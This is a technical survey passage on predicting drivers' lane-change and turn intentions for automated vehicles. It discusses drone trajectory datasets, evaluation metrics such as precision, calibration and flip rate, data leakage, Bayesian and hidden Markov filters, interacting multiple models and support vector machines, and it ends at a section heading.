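The highD measurements are much cleaner, but the drone flew only in sunny, windless weather between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. According to *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021), highD consists mainly of higher-speed traffic, so it has little data on traffic jams. The median vehicle is in view for only 13.6 seconds. With a three-second window and a six-second horizon, a lane change is usable only if the car was in view for the nine seconds before it. In *Prediction of Lane Change Intentions of Human Drivers*, the number of usable lane changes fell from 9,517 with the shortest window and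 horizon to 3,835 with the longest.

The intersections in inD have no traffic lights, so a classifier can't learn from them how drivers respond to a yellow or red light. The dataset's total number of road users includes more than 5,000 pedestrians and cyclists, so the number of vehicles is considerably smaller.

None of the three datasets provides turn signals or steering angles. *Toward Unified Practices in Trajectory Prediction Research on Drone Datasets* (Westny, Olofsson and Frisk, 2024) lists position, velocity, heading and acceleration as the data available for each road user, though for highD researchers have to estimate the heading from the velocity. The original video is unlikely to reveal turn signals, since each pixel covers about 10 centimeters of road in highD and 4 in inD, and a lamp seen from above would take up a few pixels at most. A classifier trained only on these datasets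 therefore can't use turn signals, the one cue that drivers give on purpose.

Wirthmüller and colleagues predicted the maneuvers of their own instrumented Mercedes-Benz test cars, which gave them long, uninterrupted recordings. They left out the steering wheel angle and the driver's state so that the classifier would also work on other people's cars.

### Precision, recall and rare maneuvers

Recall is the share of actual lane changes that the classifier predicted. Precision is the share of its predicted lane changes that happened. The false-alarm rate is the share of lane-keeping windows for which it predicted a lane change.

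Suppose a test set has 1,000 windows, and 20 of them come just before a lane change. A classifier with 95% recall finds 19 of the 20. If its false-alarm rate is 3%, it also predicts about 29 lane changes among the other 980 windows:

precision = 19 / (19 + 29.4) ≈ 0.39

On a balanced test set, with 500 windows of each kind, the same classifier finds 475 lane changes and raises 15 false alarms:

precision = 475 / (475 + 15) ≈ 0.97

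On a balanced test set from the highD dataset, one transformer in *Prediction of Lane Change Intentions of Human Drivers* detected 96% of lane changes at a three-second horizon, with a false-alarm rate of 2.7% and therefore a precision of 97%. *Multi-Scenario Highway Lane-Change Intention Prediction* reports that in the full highD data at the same horizon, lane keeping outnumbers left and right lane changes by about 80 to 1 each, or about 40 to 1 combined. With that imbalance, the transformer's error rates would give a precision of about 47%.

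Some papers calculate precision with a formula that assumes balanced classes. *Prediction of Highway Lane Changes Based on Prototype Trajectories* (2019) divides recall by the sum of recall and the false-alarm rate, and describes the result as the probability that a predicted lane change will happen. That description would be correct only if half of all windows preceded a lane change. In the example, the formula gives 97% even for the test set with 20 lane changes.

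Many papers also report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which depends on the mix of windows in the same way. In the example it is 96% on the balanced set and 56% on the realistic one.

Plain accuracy has the opposite problem, as it did for the turn-signal images. A program that always answered "keep" would be right for 980 of the 1,000 windows, or 98%, while the classifier in the example would be right for only 97%. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the recall of each class:

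balanced accuracy = (recall for left + recall for right + recall for keep) / 3

The program that always answers "keep" now has a balanced accuracy of 33%. But balanced accuracy is a poor measure of the number of false alarms, since a false-alarm rate of 3% lowers it by only one percentage point.

Expressing false alarms per unit of time also helps. If the windows in the example are one second apart, the classifier raises a false alarm about every 34 seconds for each car it observes. *BATON* (2026), a benchmark for predicting handovers between a driver and driving automation, fixes the number of false alarms per hour and reports the share of events caught. At one false alarm per hour, the best models caught between 2% and 28% of events, depending on the task. Predicting handovers differs from predicting lane changes, but the same test could apply to intent classifiers.

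### Early and steady predictions

Lead time is how long before the maneuver the classifier identifies it, and there are two ways to measure it. Suppose a classifier predicts "left" four seconds before the crossing, switches back to "keep", and then settles on "left" 1.5 seconds before the crossing. The lead time is four seconds if the first correct detection counts, and 1.5 seconds if the detection has to last until the crossing.

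Wirthmüller and colleagues report both when a classifier first detects a lane change and when its prediction becomes stable. For left lane changes, one of their classifiers first detected the maneuver 3.81 seconds ahead on average, but its prediction became stable only 3.11 seconds ahead, a difference of about 20 meters at highway speed. They set the decision threshold to keep the false-alarm rate below 1%. This makes the lead times much more informative, because a lower threshold would lengthen them simply by producing more lane-change predictions.

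If an average lead time covers only the maneuvers a classifier detected, it can also improve when the classifier misses the difficult cases. *BATON* avoids this by reporting the share of all events detected at least a given time ahead. In the task where a model detected 28% of events, it detected 24% of all events at least two seconds ahead and 12% at least three seconds ahead.

The flip rate measures how steady the predictions are:

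flip rate = number of changes in the predicted class / number of steps between frames

Five seconds of driving at 10 frames per second gives 50 frames, with 49 steps between them. If the predicted class changes at seven of those steps, the flip rate is about 14%. Even a perfect classifier would have a flip rate slightly above zero, because its prediction has to change once when the lane change comes within the horizon.

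*Attention-based Lane Change Prediction* measures how steady a classifier's predictions are over whole maneuvers, on the grounds that a car's controller usually reacts to the first prediction, so interrupted predictions lead to stop-and-go driving. One of its measures counts the separate predictions within each recorded maneuver. On NGSIM, a naive Bayes classifier missed only 0.2% of left lane changes, but it averaged 7.3 separate predictions for each stretch of lane keeping, compared with 4.3 for the steadiest network.

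### Calibration

A classifier can identify most lane changes and still give misleading probabilities. Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures the difference between the stated probabilities and what happened. The calculation sorts the predictions into bins by stated probability, finds the gap between the average probability and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps according to how many predictions each bin holds:

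ECE = sum over bins of (predictions in bin / all predictions) × |average probability − observed frequency|

The usual version looks only at the probability of the most likely class. Here is a made-up example for the probability of a lane change:

| Predictions | Average stated probability | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 2% | 2% | 0 points |
| 150 | 20% | 10% | 10 points |
| 50 | 80% | 60% | 20 points |

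The ECE is 0.15 × 10 + 0.05 × 20 = 2.5 percentage points. The 800 easy cases keep this average low even though the predictions most likely to make a planner brake are off by 20 points, so the individual bins are worth checking. A low ECE also doesn't show that a classifier is useful. If 2% of windows precede a lane change, a program that gives every car a 2% probability has an ECE of zero but can't distinguish the cars that are about to change lanes from the rest.

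Balanced training data are a common cause of poor calibration. About 94% of the data points that Wirthmüller and colleagues collected were lane following, and they discarded most of these so that the classifiers wouldn't concentrate on that class. The classifiers then learned from data in which the three classes were equally common. To correct for this, the researchers multiplied each probability by the real frequency of its class (3% for each kind of lane change and 94% for lane following) and rescaled the results to add up to one. For example, if a classifier gives 60% for left, 38% for keep and 2% for right, the corrected probability of a left change is:

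(0.60 × 0.03) / (0.60 × 0.03 + 0.38 × 0.94 + 0.02 × 0.03) ≈ 0.05

When Wirthmüller and colleagues used the corrected probabilities to predict the cars' sideways positions, the predictions fitted the recorded positions better.

The right correction depends on the road. *Multi-Scenario Highway Lane-Change Intention Prediction* reports that in exiD, a German dataset that includes on-ramps and off-ramps, lane keeping is only 2 to 8 times as common as each kind of lane change. Lane-change probabilities corrected for an open stretch of highway would be much too low on these roads.

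### Leakage between training and test data

Test scores are meaningful only if the test examples are new to the classifier. But splitting the data at random can put near-copies of the same moment in both the training and test sets, as with the turn-signal images.

Yuan extracted 37,570 lane-change windows from the paths of 545 vehicles, about 69 windows per vehicle, and reported 98% accuracy. The paper describes randomly splitting the data into 80% for training and 20% for testing, but doesn't mention keeping each vehicle's windows together. If the windows were split individually, nearly every vehicle in the test set was also in the training set, and the 98% is weak evidence of accuracy on new drivers.

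The usual precaution is to divide the data by vehicle or by recording. Westny and colleagues put each road user in only one set, and Wirthmüller and colleagues keep all measurements from one situation in the same set. *Early Lane Change Prediction for Automated Driving Systems* uses 50 of highD's 60 recordings for training, five for tuning and five for testing. But the 60 recordings come from six sites, so a classifier may still be tested on roads that were in its training data.

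Studies of other prediction tasks suggest that models can do much better when they are tested in places they saw in training. In *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026), self-driving models correctly drew an intersection that none of their cameras could see, because their training data included drives through the same place. *Protocol before progress* (2026) measured how leakage, in this case having the same ships in training and testing, affects predictions of ships' paths. Errors fell sharply for models that used absolute positions, but only a little for models that used motion relative to the ship. Westny and colleagues likewise warn that global coordinates may lead a model to learn patterns specific to one scene. An intent classifier that receives a car's exact position along the road could, for example, learn where drivers at one site tend to change lanes.

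Leakage can also occur when a classifier's inputs contain information from later in the recording. Krajewski and colleagues smoothed each highD trajectory using all the detections of the vehicle, including later ones. A car's recorded lateral velocity therefore depends slightly on where it went next, which an automated vehicle could not know at the time. The effect is probably small, but it makes early drifts look less noisy than they would on the road.

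### New roads and other countries

*Lane Change Intention Prediction of two distinct Populations using a Transformer* directly tests how well a network trained on drivers in one country works on drivers in another. Researchers trained one network on exiD and another on highway recordings from Hong Kong, and tested each on both datasets. They mirrored the Hong Kong data because traffic there drives on the left. The table gives the accuracies on balanced data for these two networks and for a third trained on both datasets.

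| Training data | Accuracy on German test data | Accuracy on Hong Kong test data |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 85.4% | 71.9% |
| Hong Kong | 82.0% | 75.6% |
| Both | 86.3% | 76.0% |

The paper's abstract reports a drop from 85.4% to 71.9% between two different test sets. On the same test data, the network trained in the other country scored about 3.5 percentage points lower than the one trained locally. Most of the drop in the abstract occurred because the Hong Kong lane changes were harder to predict, even for the network trained there.

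Traffic speed doesn't fully explain the loss. When the researchers kept only cars traveling at 20 to 30 meters per second, the loss from training on foreign data fell to less than one point on the Hong Kong data but rose to about seven on the German data. The experiment also can't separate the effect of different drivers from the effect of different roads. The researchers divided each dataset at random, so a network tested on data from its own country had probably trained on the same few stretches of highway, which may explain part of its advantage.

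Models can also lose accuracy at new sites within the same country. *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* (2026) tested models that predict the paths of cars changing lanes after they encounter a crash. At two new sites, one of them in another city, the errors of the paper's own model rose by 2% to 8%, while those of an older network rose by as much as 21%.

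## Bayesian filters and hidden Markov models

A Bayesian filter keeps a probability for each intent and updates it with every new measurement. Each update starts from the previous probabilities, so a car that has been drifting left for a second enters the next frame with a higher probability of "left" than a car that has just started to drift. Most filters for driver intent are hidden Markov models, in which a driver moves between a few hidden states and each state produces a typical pattern of measurements.

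### The recursive update

Kılınç and colleagues derive the update from Bayes' rule. In the formula below, "latest" is the newest observation and "past" is all the earlier ones:

P(intent | latest, past) = P(latest | intent, past) × P(intent | past) / P(latest | past)

Two independence assumptions make this easy to compute. One is that the latest observation depends only on the current intent, so P(latest | intent, past) becomes the ordinary likelihood, P(latest | intent). The other is that the current intent depends only on the intent one step earlier, which turns P(intent | past) into a sum:

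P(intent | past) = sum over previous intents of P(intent | previous intent) × P(previous intent | past)

The last factor is the posterior from the previous step, so the filter doesn't need old measurements. At each step it predicts with the transition probabilities, multiplies by the likelihoods, and divides by the total so that the results add up to one.

Here is an example with made-up numbers. The transition matrix gives the probability of moving from one intent to another between steps:

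| From | To keep | To left | To right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Left | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Right | 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 |

The filter starts at 0.90 for keep and 0.05 each for left and right. The predicted probability of "left" combines drivers who newly decide to go left with those who already intended to:

0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0565

Now the car drifts to the left. Suppose the likelihood of this drift is 0.2 for a driver keeping the lane, 0.6 for one going left and 0.05 for one going right. These don't have to add up to one, because only their ratios affect the result. Multiplying gives 0.0339 for left, out of a total of 0.2141 for all three intents, so the posterior probability of left is about 0.16. The table continues for two more steps with the same likelihoods, in the order keep, left, right.

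| Step | Predicted | Multiplied by likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8870, 0.0565, 0.0565 | 0.1774, 0.0339, 0.0028 | 0.83, 0.16, 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.8205, 0.1587, 0.0208 | 0.1641, 0.0952, 0.0010 | 0.63, 0.37, 0.004 |
| 3 | 0.6362, 0.3537, 0.0101 | 0.1272, 0.2122, 0.0005 | 0.37, 0.62, 0.001 |

### Stability and delay

A classifier that processed each frame separately and started from equal priors would have put the probability of "left" at 71% after the first observation. The filter needs three observations to raise it above 50%.

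The delay helps when the first observation was a fluke. Suppose that at the second step the car has straightened out, and the likelihoods are 0.6 for keep and 0.2 for each lane change. The filter's probability of "left" falls from 16% to 6%, and "keep" is the most likely class at both steps. The frame-by-frame classifier would have switched to "left" and back, and a planner that reacted to it would have braked unnecessarily.

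Making transitions rarer makes the filter steadier but slower. If the probability of staying in "keep" is 0.998 per step instead of 0.98, and the filter starts at 0.99 for "keep" and 0.005 for each lane change, the same drift takes five steps to raise the probability of "left" above 50%. At five steps per second, the two extra steps add 0.4 seconds, in which a car at 110 kilometers per hour travels about 12 meters.

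Engineers can estimate the transition probabilities by counting transitions in recorded data. With a four-second horizon and 25 frames per second, the label "left" lasts about 100 frames, so its probability of persisting from one frame to the next is about 0.99. For a driver who changes lanes every two and a half minutes, the same probability for "keep" is about 0.9997. The small chance of leaving "keep" also prevents the probabilities of the other intents from reaching zero, where no evidence could raise them again.

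### Where the assumptions fail

The assumption that each observation depends only on the current intent fails badly at high frame rates, because consecutive frames are nearly identical. At 25 frames per second, three such frames would raise the filter's probability estimate in the example from 5% to 62% in about a tenth of a second. Processing fewer frames helps, and so does using a likelihood that also depends on the previous observation.

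The assumption about transitions is also doubtful. Deng and Söffker (2021), in *A Review of HMM-based Approaches of Driving Behaviors Recognition and Prediction*, justify hidden Markov models partly by saying that a driver's upcoming behavior depends only on the present state. But if "left" means that the car will cross the line within four seconds, the label ends soon after the crossing, and a driver who has been in that state for 3.9 seconds is about to leave it. The filter doesn't track how long the driver has been in the state. With a persistence of 0.99, it gives every frame the same 1% chance of being the last, and more than a third of spells in that state would last more than 100 frames.

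A fixed transition matrix also does not vary with traffic. A driver closing in on a slow truck is more likely to decide to change lanes than one on an empty road, but the matrix gives both the same 1% probability. The truck can still affect the result through the likelihood if the gap ahead is one of the features.

These failures don't necessarily ruin the classification, but they can make the stated probabilities too extreme.

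### Intents or phases as hidden states

In the worked example, the hidden states are the intents, and one model covers all three. Researchers also use a separate hidden Markov model for each maneuver, with hidden states that are phases of the maneuver, such as the start of the drift, the crossing and the straightening out. *How would surround vehicles move?* (2018), a paper on predicting the motion of nearby vehicles, uses models in which a car can only stay in its current phase or move to the next. The transition probabilities account for differences in timing between drivers, and the likelihoods for differences in their paths.

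To classify a car, the software computes how probable its recent motion is under each model. It uses the same predict and multiply steps as the filter but skips normalization, so the total over all phases is the likelihood of the whole sequence. Bayes' rule then converts these likelihoods into a probability for each maneuver.

Baldan (2015), in *Analysis and comparison of driver intent identification methods*, applied this to cars approaching an intersection. The thesis divides acceleration into four levels and describes each approach as a string of letters, one per phase. Suppose a car accelerates slightly, then brakes slightly, then brakes harder. If the model for turning gives these three observations probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, the sequence has a likelihood of 0.14. If the model for going straight gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.05, its likelihood is 0.0075. With equal priors, the probability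 of a turn is about 95%. (The probabilities here are invented, but Baldan's models also have a single path through the phases, so their likelihoods are simple products like these.)

The two designs need different training. If the states are intents, researchers can label every frame from what the driver did next and count the transitions. If the states are phases of a maneuver, nobody labels them, so the software has to estimate them. The usual method, the Baum-Welch algorithm, starts with a guess at the parameters and calculates how probable each phase is at each moment of the training sequences. It uses those probabilities to re-estimate the parameters, then repeats both steps.

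Comparing whole sequences works best when one maneuver fills the window. If a driver kept the lane for four of the past five seconds and then began to drift left, the lane-keeping model may still fit most of the window better. A filter with intents as states can represent this change as a switch from "keep" to "left".

*How would surround vehicles move?* notes that some earlier systems classified maneuvers only after drivers had completed them, while another could handle partial maneuvers but had to know when they began. An automated vehicle usually has only a short stretch of motion, which may come from the middle of a lane change. A model that always starts in its first phase would fit such a stretch poorly, so it must be able to start in any phase.

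The simulator study *A Driver Behavior Recognition Method Based on a Driver Model Framework*, by Kuge and colleagues, presented one of the earliest systems with a separate model for each maneuver. Its accuracy was above 98.3%, but this is less impressive for classifying intent because the models recognized maneuvers from the driver's own steering, often when the maneuver was already under way.

*A Driving Intention Prediction Method Based on Hidden Markov Model* (2019) applies the same design to another vehicle on the road, with one model each for moving left, moving right and keeping the lane. The paper notes that the models can also include the recent motion of surrounding vehicles, but that this greatly increases the number of features. In *Lane Change Intention Recognition Models*, Yu (2019) tested hidden Markov models on the vehicle ahead, using NGSIM data. The best version replaced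 part of the model with a classifier related to the support vector machine, and correctly recognized more than 95% of maneuvers within a second of their start. This would still be useful to a following car, although the model recognizes maneuvers that have already begun rather than predicting them.

### Letting the surroundings influence intent

Jain and colleagues changed the hidden Markov model to relax both independence assumptions. Their system monitors the car's own driver and divides its observations into outside and inside features. The outside features are whether there is a lane on either side, whether an intersection, turn or exit is within 15 meters, and the car's average, highest and lowest speed over the past five seconds. The inside features describe the driver's head movements.

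An ordinary hidden Markov model would treat both groups as products of the driver's state of mind. But a driver's intention doesn't produce an intersection. In the "input-output" version, the outside features X act on the transitions between hidden states:

P(state j | previous state i, X) = exp(w_ij · X) / sum over states l of exp(w_il · X)

The software learns the weights w_ij from data. These weights determine how each feature raises or lowers the probability of moving from state i to state j, so the transition matrix can change as the car approaches an exit.

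The "autoregressive" version also lets the expected head movement depend on the previous one. For state i, the inside features follow a bell curve with this average:

average = (1 + a_i · X + b_i · previous inside features) × μ_i

Here μ_i is the state's typical head movement, and a_i and b_i are learned weights. A head that is already turning is likely to keep turning, so the model doesn't have to treat each frame of the turn as new evidence.

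Jain and colleagues trained one such model per maneuver and compared their likelihoods every 0.8 seconds. The test covered 700 events: 274 lane changes, 131 turns and 295 stretches of straight driving. The table gives the results when the software had to consider all these types of driving at once. Lead time is the time from the prediction to the start of the maneuver.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Average lead time |
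|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Markov model, outside features only | 63.9% | 60.2% | 3.3 s |
| Hidden Markov model, head movements only | 64.2% | 36.8% | 2.6 s |
| Hidden Markov model, both | 67.8% | 67.7% | 3.7 s |
| Input-output model | 74.2% | 71.2% | 3.8 s |
| Autoregressive input-output model | 77.4% | 71.2% | 3.5 s |

Most of the improvement came from making the transitions depend on the surroundings. The autoregressive step raised precision by about three points, which is close to the statistical uncertainty of the figures. It didn't improve recall, but it reduced false alarms during straight driving. Jain and colleagues report a false-positive figure of 31% for the final model, compared with 40% for the input-output model.

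These results probably overstate the system's accuracy somewhat. More than half of the test events were maneuvers, which are much rarer in ordinary driving, and with only ten drivers, the models had probably trained on most of the people they were tested on. Errors occurred when drivers gave few visible cues, as they tended to do in turn-only lanes or when relying on their memory of the surrounding traffic. The follow-up paper, *Brain4Cars* (2016), adds that most false alarms came from distracted drivers, such as those looking at the scenery or talking to passengers. On the same features, its recurrent neural network reached 84.5% precision and 77.1% recall.

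An automated vehicle can't track a human driver's head, but it could use an input-output hidden Markov model, in which the transition probabilities depend on the gap to a slow truck or the distance to an exit.

### Interacting multiple models

An interacting multiple model filter computes its likelihoods from physical models of motion. It runs several of these models side by side, such as one for a car driving straight through an intersection and one for a car braking to turn. Each model has its own Kalman filter, which predicts position and speed and then corrects them with the next measurement. The hidden state is the model the car is currently following.

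At each step, the software first mixes the models' estimates of position and speed, weighted by the probability that the car has switched from one model to another. Each Kalman filter then makes a prediction, and the software scores it by its error:

likelihood of model j = exp(−error² / (2 × variance)) / √(2π × variance)

The final step is the same update as before, with these likelihoods in place of learned ones.

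Suppose a car approaches at 12 meters per second and the filter updates ten times a second. The straight model predicts an unchanged speed, while the turning model assumes braking at 2 meters per second squared and predicts 11.8 meters per second. If the measured speed is 11.85 and the standard deviation of the error is 0.1, the observation is about 2.7 times as likely under the turning model as under the straight model. If the turning model instead assumed gentle braking at 0.5 meters per second squared, it would predict 11.95, and even a measurement of 11.95 would be only 1.13 times as likely under that model, so the filter could barely distinguish a gentle turn from measurement noise.

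Baldan found the same weakness in practice. The thesis compares several methods on GPS recordings of eight real turns and five real straight drives in Sweden. The recordings describe each drive only by the car's position, speed and acceleration, which an automated vehicle could estimate from outside the car. The table shows how long before the middle of the intersection the correct probability settled in four of these cases. The "typical trajectories" method compares the car's position and speed with those of a typical turn and a typical straight drive.

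| Approach | Typical trajectories | Hidden Markov model | Interacting multiple models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn with clear braking | 2.2 s | 2.8 s | 3.5 s |
| Turn with gentler braking | 1.2 s | 1.6 s | 1.4 s |
| Slow turn with gentle braking | 4.1 s | 0.6 s | 1.9 s |
| Straight at steady speed | 1.2 s | 1.0 s | 2.2 s |

In another turn, the car arrived slowly and didn't brake. Every method that relied on acceleration got it wrong. The typical-trajectories method got it right, but Baldan explains that this method would predict a turn for any slow car, including one going straight.

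The comparison is too small to rank the methods. Baldan had to add 21 artificial trajectories to calculate overall scores, and trained the hidden Markov models entirely on simulated driving. The comparison does show how much these filters depend on a visible change in motion. An interacting multiple model filter that uses only the target vehicle's motion can't predict a maneuver before that motion changes.

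### A filter tested on highway data

In August 2026, Kılınç and colleagues published the most thorough recent test of a Bayesian filter for lane changes. Their main version uses 16 features from highD: four describe the target vehicle's own motion, and twelve give the distance and relative speed of the six neighbors not directly alongside it. The filter runs over a window of 0.4 seconds, or ten frame-to-frame steps, and starts each window from equal probabilities.

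They tested two ways of calculating the likelihood. The first, a Gaussian mixture model, describes the observations for each intent as a weighted sum of three bell curves in 16 dimensions. The second, gradient boosting, adds up many small decision trees, each trained to reduce the errors of the ones before it.

Boosted trees give the probability of each intent for the current frame, but the filter needs a likelihood. Bayes' rule allows the conversion:

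P(observation | intent) is proportional to P(intent | observation) / P(intent)

P(intent) is the frequency of each class in the trees' training data. For example, suppose half the training examples were "keep" and a quarter each were "left" and "right". If the trees give these classes probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the filter divides each probability by the class's frequency and uses the results, 0.6, 2.4 and 0.4, as likelihoods. Without the division, the class frequencies in the training data would enter the calculation again at every step.

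The table compares the two filters with the best transformer from *Prediction of Lane Change Intentions of Human Drivers*, on test sets with equal numbers of lane-change and lane-keeping examples.

| Prediction horizon | Gaussian mixture filter | Boosted-tree filter | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 95.1% | 99.5% | – |
| 2 s | 98.0% | 99.2% | – |
| 3 s | 96.6% | 98.6% | 96.7% |
| 4 s | 91.7% | 95.2% | 92.5% |
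| 5 s | 80.0% | 91.8% | 87.8% |
| 6 s | 80.6% | 89.2% | 83.9% |

The boosted-tree filter scores higher than the transformer at every horizon for which both have results. But Kılınç and colleagues didn't have the transformer's code and took its scores from the earlier paper, so the test samples most likely differ. Their evaluation set also has only about 480 samples, so an accuracy of 95% is uncertain by roughly two percentage points either way. The lead at three and four seconds could be partly chance, but the gaps at five and six seconds are harder to attribute to chance.

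The filter contributes little to this accuracy. Boosted trees that classified each frame separately did about as well, and so did "stacked" trees that received several past frames together. A simple threshold on lateral velocity was the least accurate method at horizons of three seconds or more, and the gap widened as the horizon grew.

Data on the surrounding traffic helped the boosted trees, especially at longer horizons, but made the Gaussian mixture worse. At a four-second horizon, the mixture's balanced accuracy fell from 91.0% with only the target's own four motion features to 89.8% with all 16. Fitting bell curves in 16 dimensions requires estimating how every feature varies with every other, and those estimates become unreliable, so the drop isn't evidence that traffic is uninformative.

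### Missing measurements

To imitate blocked views, Kılınç and colleagues deleted neighbors from the data at random, either for single frames or for bursts averaging one second.

A Gaussian mixture can handle missing data about a neighboring vehicle exactly. The software drops the missing features from each bell curve and calculates the likelihood from the rest, so the missing data counts neither for nor against any intent. Boosted trees need a value for every feature. The software can fill in the values that highD uses for an empty position, a distance of 250 meters and no difference in speed, but then a hidden truck looks the same as an open road. It can also repeat the last values seen.

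With a four-second horizon, balanced accuracy changed as follows:

| Method | Nothing missing | 40% of neighbors missing | 80% missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture, missing features dropped | 89.8% | 92.2% | 92.2% |
| Boosted trees, gaps filled as empty | 94.3% | 93.3% | 92.0% |
| Boosted trees, last values repeated | 94.5% | 94.4% | 94.1% |

The Gaussian mixture improved when data were missing because it had fewer dimensions to handle. Repeating the last values worked best overall, which makes sense for short gaps because a truck that was there a second ago is probably still there. The boosted trees were also trained on data with deletions, and without that training, the version that treated gaps as empty did considerably worse.

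Most of these tests kept the target's own motion, which is the most important information. When Kılınç and colleagues deleted it as well, the Gaussian mixture's balanced accuracy fell to roughly 65% without the filter's memory, but recovered to around 85% with a window of 3.2 seconds. This is probably the clearest benefit of a filter in their experiments. When a passing truck hides the target vehicle, the filter can still use its earlier estimates.

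### Steadier predictions

The filter also made the predictions steadier. The boosted-tree filter had a flip rate about one third lower than the stacked trees, at similar accuracy. A longer window reduced the flips further, and going from no memory to unlimited memory lowered the boosted-tree filter's accuracy by less than one percentage point. The delay in the worked example therefore seems to be a small drawback on this dataset, at least when the score is averaged over many moments.

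Whether the filter improved early warning depends on what counts as a successful warning. Kılınç and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that no more than 5% of lane-keeping cars would trigger an alarm. When a single correct alarm was enough, the filter had no clear advantage over the trees alone. But when the alarm had to stay on until the car crossed the line, the filter caught more lane changes at required lead times of up to about three seconds.

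Speed is not an obstacle. Each update took less than 0.02 milliseconds on a laptop, while a new frame arrives every 40 milliseconds.

### Calibration before and after correction

Kılınç and colleagues also tested three ways of correcting the filters' lane-change probabilities, each fitted on separate recordings. Isotonic regression replaces each probability with the frequency observed for similar predictions, but never gives a higher original probability a lower corrected one. Beta calibration fits a smooth curve with three parameters. Venn-ABERS uses isotonic regression to produce a range of probabilities, which the software can reduce to a single number. The table gives the expected calibration error in percentage points.

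| Filter | Uncorrected | Isotonic | Beta | Venn-ABERS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | 9.3 | 3.6 | 5.4 | 4.1 |
| Boosted trees | 5.6 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

The corrections hardly affected accuracy. The Gaussian mixture lost about half a point, and the boosted trees gained about as much.

The averages don't show that the uncorrected boosted-tree filter underestimated some lane-change probabilities. When it gave a lane change a probability between 20% and 40%, lane changes happened considerably more often than that. Underestimating is more dangerous than overestimating, because a planner would leave too little room for a car that is about to move over.

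A larger problem is that two thirds of the cars in the test set were about to change lanes. At highD's real ratio of about 40 to 1 in favor of lane keeping, a well-calibrated 80% probability of a lane change on the test set would fall to about 5%, if the features of each class look the same in both settings. The transition probabilities could in principle account for the rarity of lane changes, but they have little effect over ten frames that start from equal probabilities. Before a planner used these probabilities, engineers would have to correct them for the real class frequencies, as Wirthmüller and colleagues did with theirs.

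Kılınç and colleagues also acknowledge that their method doesn't beat the state of the art in general, that its performance depends on the horizon and the likelihood model, and that the Gaussian mixture can perform worse at long horizons. They note that they used only one measure of calibration and that the theoretical guarantees of Venn-ABERS don't apply because successive frames aren't independent. They leave tests on in-vehicle computers and in real highway traffic to future work.

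## Support vector machines and related classifiers

A support vector machine (SVM) learns a boundary between two classes of examples and classifies a new example by the side it falls on. To classify a driver's intent, it takes the last second or so of driving as a single list of numbers. Unlike a Bayesian filter, it does not use its previous estimate to make the next one.

### Turning a window into a list of numbers

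An SVM requires input vectors of the same length, which a sliding window provides. Suppose the software measures a car's lateral position, lateral velocity, speed and gap to the vehicle ahead ten times a second. A one-second window holds 40 measurements, which the software lists in a single vector. Every tenth of a second, it drops the oldest four measurements, adds the newest four and classifies the new vector.

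Researchers often summarize the measurements in a window instead of keeping every one. To classify drivers near intersections, Amsalu, Homaifar and colleagues (2015) calculated ten statistics, including the mean, variance, minimum and maximum, for each of speed, acceleration and yaw rate. This gave 30 features.

Summary statistics reduce noise, but they lose the order of events. For example, a car leaving the lane center might be 0, 0.1, 0.2 and then 0.3 meters from it, while a car returning to the center might be 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and then 0 meters away. The two sets of distances have the same mean and variance, and none of the ten statistics distinguishes the two cars. Including a rate of change, such as lateral velocity, mostly solves the problem.

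### The widest margin

In its simplest form, an SVM calculates a score from the vector x:

score = w · x + b

Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that lane changes get positive scores and lane keeping gets negative ones. Many boundaries may separate the training examples, and the SVM uses the one with the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest examples on either side.

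Here is an example with two features, the car's speed toward the left line in tenths of a meter per second and its distance from the lane center in tenths of a meter. The lane keeper nearest the other class is at (1, 1), and the nearest lane changer is at (3, 3). The best boundary runs midway between them:

score = 0.5 × speed toward line + 0.5 × distance from center − 2

These two examples, the support vectors, score −1 and +1. The other examples don't affect the boundary as long as they stay outside the margin. A new car that is 0.3 meters from the center and drifting at 0.2 meters per second scores 0.5, so the SVM classifies it as changing lanes.

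The margin is 2/‖w‖ wide, or 2.83 in this example, so the widest margin has the smallest weights. Real classes overlap, because some drivers drift and then return. The full problem therefore allows exceptions at a price:

minimize ½‖w‖² + C × (sum of ξ_i)

subject to y_i × (w · x_i + b) ≥ 1 − ξ_i and ξ_i ≥ 0

Here y_i is +1 for a lane change and −1 for lane keeping. The slack ξ_i is zero for an example outside the margin on the correct side, and more than one for an example on the wrong side of the boundary. Engineers choose C, and a large value penalizes slack more heavily, so the boundary follows the training data more closely, including its errors.

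This problem has no false minima where training could get stuck. The Baum-Welch algorithm for hidden Markov models can get stuck at a local optimum, so researchers often run it from several random starting points.

### Curved boundaries and three classes

A straight boundary is often the wrong shape. The distance a car needs to stop grows with the square of its speed, for example, so a curve separates drivers who can still stop at a light from those who can't. A kernel, which measures how similar two vectors are, lets an SVM learn such curves:

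score = sum over training examples of α_i × y_i × K(x_i, x) + b

Training sets the weights α_i, which are zero for every example except the support vectors. A common choice of kernel is the Gaussian radial basis function:

K(x_i, x) = exp(−‖x_i − x‖² / (2σ²))

The kernel equals one for identical vectors and falls toward zero as they move apart. A new car therefore gets a high score if its recent motion resembles that of the lane-changing support vectors. The kernel lets the classifier separate the classes linearly in a space with many more dimensions, without calculating any coordinates there. Because the kernel depends on distances, engineers first have to put the features on a common scale. Otherwise a 50-meter difference in the gap ahead would far outweigh a difference of 0.3 meters per second in lateral velocity.

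An SVM separates only two classes, so distinguishing three (keep, left and right) requires several SVMs. In the one-versus-one method, one SVM compares keep with left, another keep with right, and a third left with right. The class with the most votes is chosen, but each class can receive one vote, so the software needs a rule for ties. The one-versus-rest method trains one SVM per class against all the others and chooses the class with the highest score. Amsalu and colleagues used one-versus-one for four classes (straight, left, right and stop), which takes six SVMs.

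### From a score to a probability

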